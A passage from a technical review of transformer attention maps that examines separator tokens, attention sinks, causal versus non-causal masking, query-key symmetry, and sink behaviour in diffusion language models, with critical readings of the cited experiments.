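| First 3, nearest 380 | 70.9 (48%) | 63.4 (53%) |
| First 3, nearest 256 | 69.7 (26%) | 62.1 (38%) |

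For the same amount of memory, separators are clearly more useful on GSM8K than additional recent tokens or tokens at regular intervals. The kind of separator also matters, as accuracy was 76.7 percent with four kinds instead of nine and fell to 70.7 percent with only two. Going from four kinds to two reduced memory by only another 1.5 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that separators compress their segments, but heads attending to separators as a no-op could also explain part of the result. If some heads use separators as sinks, hiding them would damage the output even if the separators held no information about their segments, just as dropping the first token does. The mask keeps the first three tokens, which should limit this damage but may not prevent it in heads that use a comma or a newline as their sink. Comparing separators with other frequent tokens, such as "the",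 would also show whether the benefit is specific to boundaries.

The tasks don't require much of a summary either. The GSM8K prompts contain eight solved examples before the problem to be solved, and a problem with its solution usually fits within 256 tokens. Any summary held in the separators outside the window would therefore mainly cover the examples, which a model can use without remembering their details. Hiding everything outside the window except the first three tokens lowered the score by only 8 points.

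In a harder test, the model must find one fact, the "needle", in a long text. Chen and colleagues report that Llama 3 can usually do this under their mask. They take this as evidence that separators hold the fact, since the keys and values of the fact's own tokens are gone. However, the version of Llama they used for this test had a window of 2,048 tokens and kept full attention in the first two and last two layers, so the model could still read the needle directly in those four layers.

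Models trained under the mask are a separate case because training forces them to store distant information in the few tokens they can still read. Chen and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia from scratch and measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The standard model had a perplexity of 34.8. Models with a window of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 40.1 if they could also read separators outside the window and 44.0 if they could not. A model with separators and a window of 128 did better than the standard one, at 30.2.

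After only 200 steps of fine-tuning under the mask, an existing model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 77.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 77.3 percent for the original under the same stricter scoring. These results show that separators can hold useful summaries when a model has to put them there, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such summaries.

### Patching, erasing and swapping punctuation

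*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether commas and full stops carry the positive or negative tone of the phrases before them. The researchers patched the values at the punctuation marks and held the attention maps fixed so that the model could not stop attending to the patched tokens. Patching the punctuation had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when the question followed directly, 0.63 times with 10 unrelated tokens in between, and 0.92 times with 18. This is good evidence that the punctuation holds a summary, though sentiment is a simple property that takes little space to store.

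In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer logical reasoning questions with true, false or unknown. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models reached accuracies of 93 to 96 percent.

They then set vectors in the residual stream to zero after one layer at a time. Zeroing only the vectors at the full stops and the question mark tests whether those vectors are necessary, and zeroing all the others tests whether the punctuation vectors alone are sufficient.

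| Model | Layers in which punctuation is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

In layers 12, 15 and 17 of Gemma, punctuation held enough information for the answer, but it was not necessary because other tokens held that information too.

The question mark accounts for much of the GPT-2 result. On its own, it was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. In the example prompts it is the final token, where a causal model normally produces its answer. The information for the answer has to reach that position whatever token is there, so the question mark's importance in late layers is weak evidence about separators.

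The full stops are a better test, but the results for them are harder to explain. In layers 0 to 4 of GPT-2, they were necessary but not sufficient. Keeping only the full stops after layer 7 also gave high accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest from this that information moves from the full stops to the question mark at that layer. But the question comes last in the printed examples, and a causal model can't pass information from the question back to earlier full stops. If the test prompts had the same order, keeping only the full stops would have erased the question, and the high accuracy would need another explanation.

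Zeroing tokens also creates unusual inputs, which affect the results. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark was left, but it gradually fell as Chauhan and colleagues restored the other tokens and kept the full stops zeroed. They suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark. Since restoring correct information made the model less accurate, the tests measure more than where information is stored.

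Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another prompt, which avoids setting it to zero, and then asked about the first sentence. In DeepSeek, about 20 percent of answers matched the other prompt when the swap was made at most layers, but about 60 percent did at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the vectors at the words of the first sentence lost most of its effect at about the same layer. This suggests that the sentence's content reaches the full stop in the early layers and soon moves on to later tokens, so the full stop holds it only briefly.

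The differences between the three models have several possible causes. Chauhan and colleagues mention that the models can handle different lengths of text and that Gemma learned partly by imitating another model. They also fine-tuned the models differently, adjusting all of GPT-2's parameters but using a method that makes only small updates to the other two. They ran the zeroing tests only on punctuation, so the results don't show whether other tokens would have mattered as much.

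McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, study how much structure a summary can contain. They approximate a vector as a sum of terms, one for each word paired with its role in the sentence. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can change the role of "clever" in the vector so that the model behaves as if the lawyer were clever. Some of their edits change the vectors at full stops after lists and sentences. Such edits show that a full stop's vector can contain who did what in a form the model can use, but they don't show how much the model relies on that information when it can also get it from the words themselves.

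### Recovering earlier text from one token

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text each token's vectors contain. They combined a token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the earlier text from that combined vector. A lower loss means more of the text can be recovered. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the lowest losses, and nouns gave some of the highest.

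The result is evidence that punctuation tokens carry information, but it doesn't support a special role for boundaries. A determiner usually opens a phrase instead of closing one, so it isn't a natural place to summarize a segment. Tokens for words with little meaning of their own may just be able to hold more information about the context. A separately trained decoder can also recover information that the original model never uses.

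Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether such tokens matter by deleting them from prompts. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on BABILong, where the model must find facts scattered through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Stop words are common function words such as "the", "and" and "in".

| Model | MMLU: full text | No punctuation | No stop words | BABILong: full text | No punctuation | No stop words |
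|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by about 1 point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on BABILong. The larger drop on BABILong's long texts is consistent with punctuation holding a summary, since a summary would matter more in a long text. But deleting punctuation also makes sentence boundaries harder to find, which could itself lower scores. A small drop also doesn't prove that punctuation is unimportant when it is present, because the model could store the same summary at another token when punctuation is missing.

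*What Layers When* (2025) added learned gates to a Llama model with about a billion parameters, so that it could skip computation for less important tokens. Punctuation received very high gate values in all layers, but so did the opening marker, which can't summarise anything because it can attend only to itself. High gate values are therefore weak evidence that the model was building summaries at punctuation.

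### Adding and changing separators

If models use boundaries to organise information, making the boundaries clearer might help. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) inserted an artificial marker after every sentence in the prompt, including the solved examples, so that the model would continue the pattern in its answer. The table gives accuracy without and with the marker. DROP is a reading test that requires combining facts from a passage.

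| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 → 70.0 | 73.9 → 81.7 | 38.1 → 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9 → 67.3 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 46.4 → 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.6 → 86.4 | 90.1 → 92.0 | 58.7 → 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 → 74.8 | 95.0 → 95.3 | 75.1 → 79.1 |

Placing the same number of markers at random helped only a little, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. Markers at fixed intervals worked best every 32 to 64 tokens, close to the typical length of a sentence, but markers at actual sentence ends worked better. Adding an extra full stop or newline gave mixed results, and adding the word "and" often made the model worse.

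The last token of a sentence attended much more to the inserted markers than to natural punctuation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the markers are anchors for organising information, but they could equally be attention sinks, since they are identical and appear regularly. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with markers raised its MMLU score by about 1 point when it wrote out its reasoning but lowered it slightly when it answered directly, so the markers could improve performance by helping the model divide its written reasoning into clearer steps. Liu and colleagues say that causal tests are still needed.

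The character that separates the examples in a prompt can have an even larger effect. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters between solved MMLU questions, changing nothing else. Accuracy varied by 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest with a newline (52.0 percent) and lowest with an ampersand (33.7 percent). Accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama still varied by 16 points.

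Su and colleagues attribute the effect to attention. They had Llama-3.1-8B look up a key in a list and return its value, with either a newline or a space as the separator. The "attention score" of the correct key was 25 percent higher with the newline. They calculated this score by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes, and not from attention weights. The experiment therefore shows that the output depended more on the correct key when the separator was a newline, as expected if the model found the key more often with that separator, but it doesn't show that any head attended to the key more strongly.

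The comparison also changes more than which separator is used. Llama's tokenizer usually joins a space to the word that follows, so a prompt that separates examples with spaces may have no separate token to hold a summary. When Su and colleagues added a line stating which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU accuracy rose from 49.7 to 63.9 percent, which suggests that models often have trouble recognising the format. The separators hadn't changed, so their capacity to store a summary can't have been the only problem.

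### Markers between images

Models that accept several images place special markers before and after each one. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that these markers produce short columns in Qwen2.5-VL's attention map. For example, tokens of the third image attend strongly to the third marker but only weakly to the other two. Tokens within each image also attend to one another, forming a triangular block. Removing the markers or replacing them with other special tokens made the blocks disappear and lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

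Tokens in a causal model can read only what comes before them, so a marker that an image's tokens can read can't be a summary of that image. Lee and colleagues describe it as a tag. Attention to the marker isn't a no-op, because every token of the image adds the marker's value, scaled by a large weight, to its own vector. This shared component distinguishes the image's tokens from those of other images. In the third image, the image's own marker contributed about 15 times as much as the second image's marker and 30 times as much as the first's.

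They strengthened the tags by multiplying their vectors by a constant greater than 1. Attention from the third image to the other two fell by about half, while attention within the third image hardly changed. Accuracy on MuirBench, a test with several images per question, rose from 37.3 to 42.4 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model. Gains for other models were mostly below 3 points, and a few scores fell slightly.

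### Which explanation fits which model

BERT's SEP marker is the clearest case of a no-op, since both its own attention and the gradients are evidence against a summary. Full stops in the fine-tuned GPT-2 and DeepSeek models do seem to carry the content of a sentence, but mainly around layer 4, and the fine-tuned Gemma doesn't depend on them. In Llama 3, keeping separators helps more than keeping the same number of other tokens, but nobody has yet ruled out that some of this benefit comes from their use as sinks. Both explanations can also hold in the same model, because one head can read a summary from a comma while another attends to the comma as a no-op, and a map averaged over the two heads would show a single bright column.

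## How do attention maps change when tokens can look ahead?

BERT's attention maps differ from those of GPT-2 and Llama partly because BERT has no causal mask. A causal mask stops each row at the main diagonal, so the map is a lower triangle, while a map without the mask can fill the whole square. The mask causes this difference even before the model is trained.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that under a causal mask, no other token changes the first token's vector. Early tokens in general receive no information from the tokens that follow them. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) measured the effect of this in models that take in an image as a sequence of small patches, using the patches' vectors to label the pixels. Accuracy on the first patch was 62 percent with causal attention and 76 percent with non-causal attention. On the third patch, it was 71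 and 79 percent.

The triangular mask also lets a model reuse the keys and values it has stored for earlier tokens, because adding more text can't change those tokens' vectors. In a non-causal model, a new token can change the vectors at every other position, so the model has to recompute their keys and values in every layer after the first.

### Bright early columns

A causal mask gives early columns more total weight, even when a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows. With four tokens, the column totals for such a head are 2.08 (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, whereas without the mask each column totals 1.

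For a text of n tokens, the total of column j under even causal attention is

Σ 1/i ≈ ln(n/j), with i running from j to n

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first column totals about 7.5, the middle column about 0.69 and the last column 0.001. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026), which uses this formula, also proves that any causal head that moves information between positions must have unequal column totals. Suppose that every column of a causal map adds up to 1, as every row does. Only the last token can attend to the last token, so that cell must be 1 and the rest of the last row must be 0. Removing the last row and column leaves a smaller map with the same property, and repeating the step shows that every token attends only to itself.

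A fair comparison of columns has to correct for the number of positions that can read each token. Gu and colleagues do this by averaging each column over only those positions. In the four-token example with even attention, the averages are 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. Early columns still look stronger because the average doesn't correct for early rows dividing their weight among fewer tokens.

Dividing each column total by the total it would have under even attention corrects for the advantage earlier tokens get when tokens can't look ahead. For the map of "Birds sing at dawn" at the start, the totals of 2.61, 0.97, 0.33 and 0.08 become ratios of 1.25, 0.90, 0.57 and 0.33. "Birds" still receives more than it would under even attention, but its lead over "dawn" shrinks from a factor of about 30 to a factor of about 4.

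Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, estimated the effect of position from the data instead. They averaged the columns over all heads of a model, weighting each head by the size of what it writes from a token. They then divided each text into 50 stretches and removed the average for each stretch. Across 67 causal models and 850 texts, one model's corrected column strengths had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same text, and 0.02 with their consensus on a different text. Once the position effect is removed, the bright columns evidently depend far more on the text than on the model. The correction also removes much of any learned preference for the start of a text, so it isn't suitable for studying sinks at the first token.

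The effect of the mask grows over several layers. If each token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the last of four tokens draws 25 percent of its information from the first token after one layer. If the layers replaced each vector with the average of the vectors it attends to, the share would be 52 percent after two layers and 72 percent after three, because the second and third tokens also carry information from the first. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this effect in simplified networks with masked attention. Real models keep each token's own vector in the residual stream, which slows the growth of the first token's share.

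### Patterns that point forward

Some attention patterns are possible only without the causal mask. Clark and colleagues found nine BERT heads that put more than half their weight on a neighbouring token. Five attend to the next token, which gives a diagonal one cell above the main one. These are in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with two in layer 2. The other four attend to the previous token and are in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. When BERT fills in a hidden word, the word on the right can be as useful as the word on the left.

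BERT's grammatical heads also often attend to later tokens. The head for determiners attends from a determiner to its noun (from "the" to "house" in "the old house"), and the head for prepositions attends from a preposition to its object. In a causal model, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the link can only run from "house" back to "the", and the combined information ends up at "house" instead of "the". Searching a causal model for BERT's determiner pattern would find nothing, even if the model had a head that linked the same pairs of words in reverse.

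The first row also changes, because BERT's opening marker can read the whole text. Its attention is very broad in the last layer, where Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89, the same as for weight spread evenly over 49 tokens. During training, BERT uses this marker's vector to predict whether the second half of the input follows the first, so collecting information from the whole text is useful. The sink is usually the opening marker in causal models but SEP in most layers of BERT, according to Xiao and colleagues.

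Repeated sequences show the difference between causal and non-causal attention most clearly. *Induction Meets Biology* studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two non-causal models that predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Each test sequence contained two copies of a segment, one of which had a hidden amino acid. In the simplest version, the sequences were random and the copies identical, and both models predicted the hidden amino acid correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

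Heads that match the two copies of a repeated sequence produce two partial diagonals, one on each side of the main diagonal, because each copy can attend to the other. A causal induction head can produce only the lower one. Its line is also at a different distance from the main diagonal. In A B C D A B C D, a causal induction head at the second B attends to the first C, three places back, because the model predicts the next token. A protein model with the first C hidden predicts the token at that same position, so the matching head attends to the second C, four places ahead.

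The matching depends on other heads in the early layers, which attend at fixed distances to the left and right and bring information about neighbours to the hidden position. Matching heads in the middle layers then find the same place in the other copy. The researchers identified 149 heads in ESM-3 that consistently contributed to the task when the copies differed slightly. Of these, 99 attended at fixed distances, 43 favoured certain amino acids and the other 7 matched the copies.

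They also tested whether the components they had selected were enough to preserve the model's performance. They replaced the output of each remaining head and MLP with its output for a sequence in which one copy no longer matched. About 17 percent of the model's components preserved at least 85 percent of its performance, measured by the probability of the correct amino acid. This is better evidence than the diagonals alone that the matching heads are part of the process, though the test covers all the selected components together.

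### Symmetry between queries and keys

Training without a causal mask also leaves traces in a model's matrices. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, combined the query and key matrices into one matrix, M = W_QᵀW_K. Leaving out RoPE, the logit for position i reading position j is

x_iᵀ M x_j / √d

If M is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged, then the match between tokens i and j is the same in both directions. If M instead has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 2), and two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), then the first token's match with the second is 3, but the second's match with the first is only 1, so the relation is partly directional.

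To measure this, Saponati and colleagues split M into a symmetric part S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part N = (M − Mᵀ)/2, then compare their sizes:

s = (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖M‖²

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. It is 0.78 for the small example. The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2 instead of the stated 1. Comparisons between models hold with either formula.

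A second score, for directionality, compares the unusually long rows of M with its unusually long columns. The score is (r − c)/(r + c), where r is the combined length of the long rows and c is that of the long columns, so a negative score means that long columns dominate. Each column of M corresponds to one number in the vector of the token being read, and a long column means that this number strongly influences the logit. The table gives the median over each model's layers.

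| Model | Attention | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Non-causal | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Non-causal | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | Non-causal | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | Causal | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | Causal | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Causal | 0.00 | −0.65 or 0.01 |

The explanation comes from how training changes M. When token j helps predict token i, the update adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to M. In non-causal training, i also helps predict j, which adds a multiple of x_j x_iᵀ. If the two multiples are similar, their sum is nearly symmetric. Causal training uses only the earlier token to predict the later one, so the second term is missing. Saponati and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, causal updates produce more long columns than long rows on average.

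The difference in symmetry is large for most models, but ModernBERT scores about the same as GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B. Sharing keys between several heads may also explain the scores closest to zero, since every model in the study that scored 0.03 or less does this, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The evidence for directionality is weaker. The smallest BERT scores −0.79, which makes it more directional than any of the causal models, and the paper lists Llama-3-8B twice with very different scores. In models such as T5, which have both a non-causal and a causal part, the two parts did not differ significantly in directionality.

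For a cleaner comparison, Saponati and colleagues trained the same 12-layer architecture either to fill in hidden tokens or to predict the next one. Both versions started with symmetry scores near zero, and the models that filled in hidden tokens became more symmetric. The attention mask and the training task changed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Initializing a non-causal model with symmetric matrices also lowered its final loss in most cases. On Wikipedia, the loss was 0.812 instead of 0.984 for a 4-layer model, and 0.247 instead of 0.256 for a 12-layer model. On a smaller dataset of online comments, the 12-layer model did slightly worse with symmetric initialization.

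Even a perfectly symmetric M wouldn't make the attention map symmetric. The softmax divides each row by its own total, so equal logits in different rows can become different weights. The scores also describe a whole layer, which can contain both a next-token head and a previous-token head, each with a strongly directional map.

### Masks that combine both kinds of attention

Many models let only some tokens look ahead. Several of the attention masks that do this come from work on diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. The table shows the column totals of a four-token map under even attention for each mask. In the second and third rows, the first two tokens are the prompt.

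| Mask | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Non-causal prompt, causal answer | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Causal prompt, non-causal answer | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two blocks of two tokens | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Non-causal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a non-causal prompt and a causal answer, every position can read every prompt token. Gu and colleagues trained a small model this way with a five-token prompt. A sink still formed on a single token, but it could be any token in the prompt. The sink in an ordinary causal model therefore seems to form on the first token partly because that is the only token every position can read.

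*PreDiff-LM* (2026) uses the opposite arrangement to turn a causal model into a diffusion language model. The prompt keeps its causal mask, while each answer token can attend to the whole prompt and the whole answer. The map has a triangle in the top left corner, an empty area to its right and a full rectangle below. The prompt tokens are already known, so they don't need to look ahead, and keeping their causal mask lets the model process them as it learned to in its original training.

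Block masks divide the text into blocks. A token can look ahead within its own block and back at all earlier blocks, which produces a staircase of squares along the main diagonal. Once a block is complete, its keys and values no longer change, so the model can store them. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) compared this with a version in which only the block the model is filling in can look ahead, and finished text is strictly causal. After 2,000 training steps from the same causal model, the version with look-ahead in every block averaged 31.4 on four mathematics and coding tests, while the version with causal finished text averaged 48.6. As with *PreDiff-LM*, the advantage may come from staying close to the original model's training, and it might not hold for a model trained from scratch.

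*Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplies information from later tokens without changing the causal attention mask. It adds a second component to some layers, a type of network called Mamba, which reads the sequence from right to left and keeps a compressed running summary. At each position, this component adds a scaled version of the summary to the residual stream. The scale starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the causal one, and training can then increase the scale.

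Seeing later tokens should help most near the start of a text. If half of 100 tokens are hidden at random, position 10 has about 45 visible tokens to its right, while position 90 has about 5. Chen and colleagues trained causal and non-causal versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, along with a version using their own design, on 60 billion tokens. Their design outperformed the causal version on most tests and the non-causal version on average. It also produced text 2.4 to 12.9 times as fast as the non-causal version, because it can reuse stored keys and values.

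This model's attention maps are empty above the main diagonal, although information does move from later tokens to earlier ones. An empty cell shows only that no attention head used that link, so information may still move between those two positions in designs that have other routes.

### Converting a causal model

Researchers also remove the mask from existing causal models to use them for text embedding, which represents a whole text as one vector for search or comparison. Causal attention is a handicap for this because if two texts begin with the same words, those words get identical vectors in both, however differently the texts continue.

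When tokens can look ahead, the first layer's original logits stay the same, but the softmax in every row except the last now includes logits for later tokens too. If the original cells receive 40 percent of a row's new weight, each of their weights shrinks to 40 percent of its former size. The first row, which had a single weight of 1, now spreads its weight across all the tokens. The last row doesn't change because its token could already attend to every token. Deeper layers then receive vectors unlike any in training, so their queries, keys and logits change too.

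*Token Prepending* (2024) reports that removing the mask over the input sentence without further training cut the average score on sentence-similarity tasks from 76.9 to 43.7. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) found that the effect depends on the model. The table gives average scores on 56 text-embedding datasets.

| Stage | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 44.0 | 42.5 |
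| Mask removed, no training | 30.6 | 46.9 |
| Trained to fill in hidden tokens | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| Also trained to compare sentences | 56.2 | 56.8 |

In the first round of training, which took only 1,000 steps, the model learned to fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides, but it predicted each one from the vector one position earlier, as a causal model does. The second round trained it to produce similar vectors for the same sentence on two passes, each with different random parts of the network switched off, and different vectors for different sentences. Since the last two rows of the table have no causal counterpart, they don't show how much of the gain comes from looking ahead.

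Attention sinks may explain part of the damage from removing the causal mask. The first token of a causal model is a reliable sink partly because it takes in no information from other tokens, which is no longer true without the mask. In *Look Both Ways and No Sink*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that sinks affect how well a converted model works without further training. Their method chooses the mask separately for each layer.

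Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tested how removing the causal mask changes the information in individual tokens' vectors. They used five-word sentences and trained a small classifier to predict from one word's vector whether the subject or object was animate. With a causal Llama model, the classifier did poorly on words that came before the subject or object it was predicting. After they removed the mask and trained the model to fill in hidden tokens, accuracy was closer to BERT's, which was high at every position. However, the converted model's accuracy for the subject declined noticeably for words further to the right, while the causal model's stayed fairly stable.

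The shift of attention from earlier words to later ones may contribute to this decline, though Feng and colleagues measured vectors, not attention maps. Further training to compare sentences largely restored the information about earlier words while keeping the new information about later ones.

Whether removing the causal mask is worthwhile depends on the model and its training. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports substantial gains from removing it in models that search for pages by their appearance and text. *Causal2Vec* (2025) found that many models don't benefit, and kept the mask. It uses a small non-causal model to summarise the text in one extra token, which the main model can read using causal attention.

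In *Learn Before Represent* (2026), causal attention also worked better than non-causal attention in specialised subjects. The model had first learned to compress information into a few tokens under a causal mask, and removing the mask probably disrupted that compression.

A causal model can keep some of the mechanisms it has learned when it is converted to a diffusion model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared two causal models with diffusion models made from them. The converted models kept more of the originals' most important components on tasks that mainly depend on earlier text, and reorganised more on tasks that require coordinating the whole text. The mask may not be the only cause of these changes, because the training data and task also changed.

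## What do attention maps look like in diffusion language models?

A masked diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens, and predicts a token for every masked position in one pass. It keeps only some of these predictions, usually those with the highest probability, and leaves the other positions masked. It repeats this on the partly filled text until no masks remain.

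Each pass of a diffusion model produces a new map for every head, so a model that fills 128 positions one at a time produces 128 maps per head. A causal model also runs once per token, but each run only adds a row at the bottom of the map. In a diffusion model, filling one position can change any cell, so a single heatmap shows only one pass.

Masked positions are hard to tell apart at the first step because they all start from the same vector. In the first layer, a head that uses RoPE can distinguish one mask from another only by its distance from the token that is attending. The masks' vectors diverge as they take in information from the prompt and, in later steps, from the tokens already filled in.

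Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, compared three open models. LLaDA-8B was trained from scratch as a diffusion model. It fills blocks of text from left to right, but can fill the positions within a block in any order. These blocks only set the order of filling, so every position can attend to the whole text, unlike with the block masks described earlier. MMaDA-8B, which was developed from LLaDA and also handles images, works the same way. Dream-7B started from the weights of a causal model, Qwen2.5, and can fill any position at any time. It still predicts each token from the position before it, so row 19 of its attention map shows what it used to fill position 20.

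### Sinks that move

To find sinks, Rulli and colleagues averaged each column of a head's map at every step. All three models had a few columns that stood out, but in LLaDA and Dream the sinks often moved to different positions between steps.

In LLaDA, a sink typically stayed on one token for several steps and then vanished, but one appeared at step 96 and was gone at step 97. In the plotted head, the largest sink moved to the right as the model completed more blocks. Deeper layers had fewer sinks, usually one or two. In some heads of the deepest layers, masked and unmasked tokens attended to different sinks. When the model has just finished a block, all the masked tokens are to the right of the unmasked ones, so the map of such a head has one bright column in its upper rows and another in its lower rows.

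Dream's attention sinks often began at the rightmost masked token and moved left as the model filled in text. Their positions didn't depend on what the tokens were. This pattern was clearest in the early layers. MMaDA's sinks mostly stayed where they first appeared, and most of its layers had no clear sink.

Rulli and colleagues suggest that Dream's sinks depend on position because the model started from causal weights. However, causal models usually have their sink on the first token, so Dream can't simply have inherited a sink at the other end of the text. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* also suggests that inheritance is limited. It compared the 1,000 most influential connections in Dream with those in Qwen2.5 on four tasks. Shared connections made up between 0.8 and 29 percent of the combined set.

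Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, separately measured how sinks move by adding up attention over all layers and heads and tracking the sinks' average position, weighted by strength. This average hardly moved in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but in LLaDA and Dream its variance was orders of magnitude larger, and it drifted from earlier to later positions. This drift is consistent with the leftward movement in some of Dream's heads, since a sum over all heads can move the other way.

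The weighted average position can also change when no sink moves. Two fixed sinks at positions 10 and 200 have an average position of 105 if they are equally strong, and 152.5 if the second is three times as strong. Maps of single heads are better evidence that sinks move.

### Which tokens become sinks

Rulli and colleagues found that newlines and mask tokens each made up about 37 percent of the sinks in LLaDA. Full stops, commas and end-of-text markers were also common. In Dream, 32 percent of the sinks were masks and 9 percent were newlines. In MMaDA, the figures were 17 and 18 percent, and many other sinks were markers from the prompt's template.

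These shares don't account for how common each token is. The models filled 128 positions in 128 steps, so on average about half of those positions were masked. Masks could make up 37 percent of LLaDA's sinks even if its heads had little preference for them. Newlines are much rarer, so their 37 percent shows a strong preference.

In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found very different figures, apparently also for LLaDA: 61 percent of sinks were newlines, 29 percent were end-of-text markers and only 2 percent were masks. They averaged the maps of all heads in a layer before looking for sinks, which hides a sink that only a few heads use. They also used different texts, so the two counts don't settle how often masks act as sinks.

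Rulli and colleagues count a token as a sink if its average incoming attention weight exceeds the average for the other tokens by at least 3. But attention weights and their averages can't exceed 1, so no token could meet this threshold. Their appendix shows that a threshold of 3 excludes at least 96 percent of the tokens in a 64-token sequence, but it doesn't give the scale of the score.

The scores may be column totals instead of averages. A sink among 64 tokens would then need a total of about 4, or four times its even share. Multiplying every score by the same number wouldn't change which token ranks first, so the problem doesn't affect experiments on the strongest sinks, but it does make the counts of sink tokens harder to interpret.

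### Masking the strongest sinks

Rulli and colleagues then tested whether the models need their sinks. In every head and layer, they blocked all attention in the current step to the tokens that scored highest in the previous step's map. The table shows percentage accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, with a margin of about 1 point for most entries.

| Model | No sinks masked | 1 masked | 5 masked | 10 masked |
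|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (causal) | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, masking one sink left LLaDA's and MMaDA's scores unchanged and raised Dream's from 60 to 64 percent, which is within the margin of error. Llama's score fell from 66 percent to zero.

The paper describes the loss from masking one sink as under 1 percent in all the diffusion models, but Dream lost 3 points on GSM8K. Masking ten sinks lowered LLaDA's score by 21 points and MMaDA's by 17. Since LLaDA's deeper layers have only one or two sinks each, masking ten tokens must also block many that aren't sinks. Masking ten random tokens would have shown how much of the drop was specific to sinks.

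The comparison with Llama is also uneven. For the diffusion models, Rulli and colleagues blocked the token with the highest score in the whole attention map. For Llama, they blocked the token that the last token attended to most. In many heads this is the first token, but in previous-token and induction heads it is the token they move information from, so the Llama test disables useful links along with sinks. In a diffusion model, a head with a diagonal pattern would lose only one column and keep most of its diagonal.

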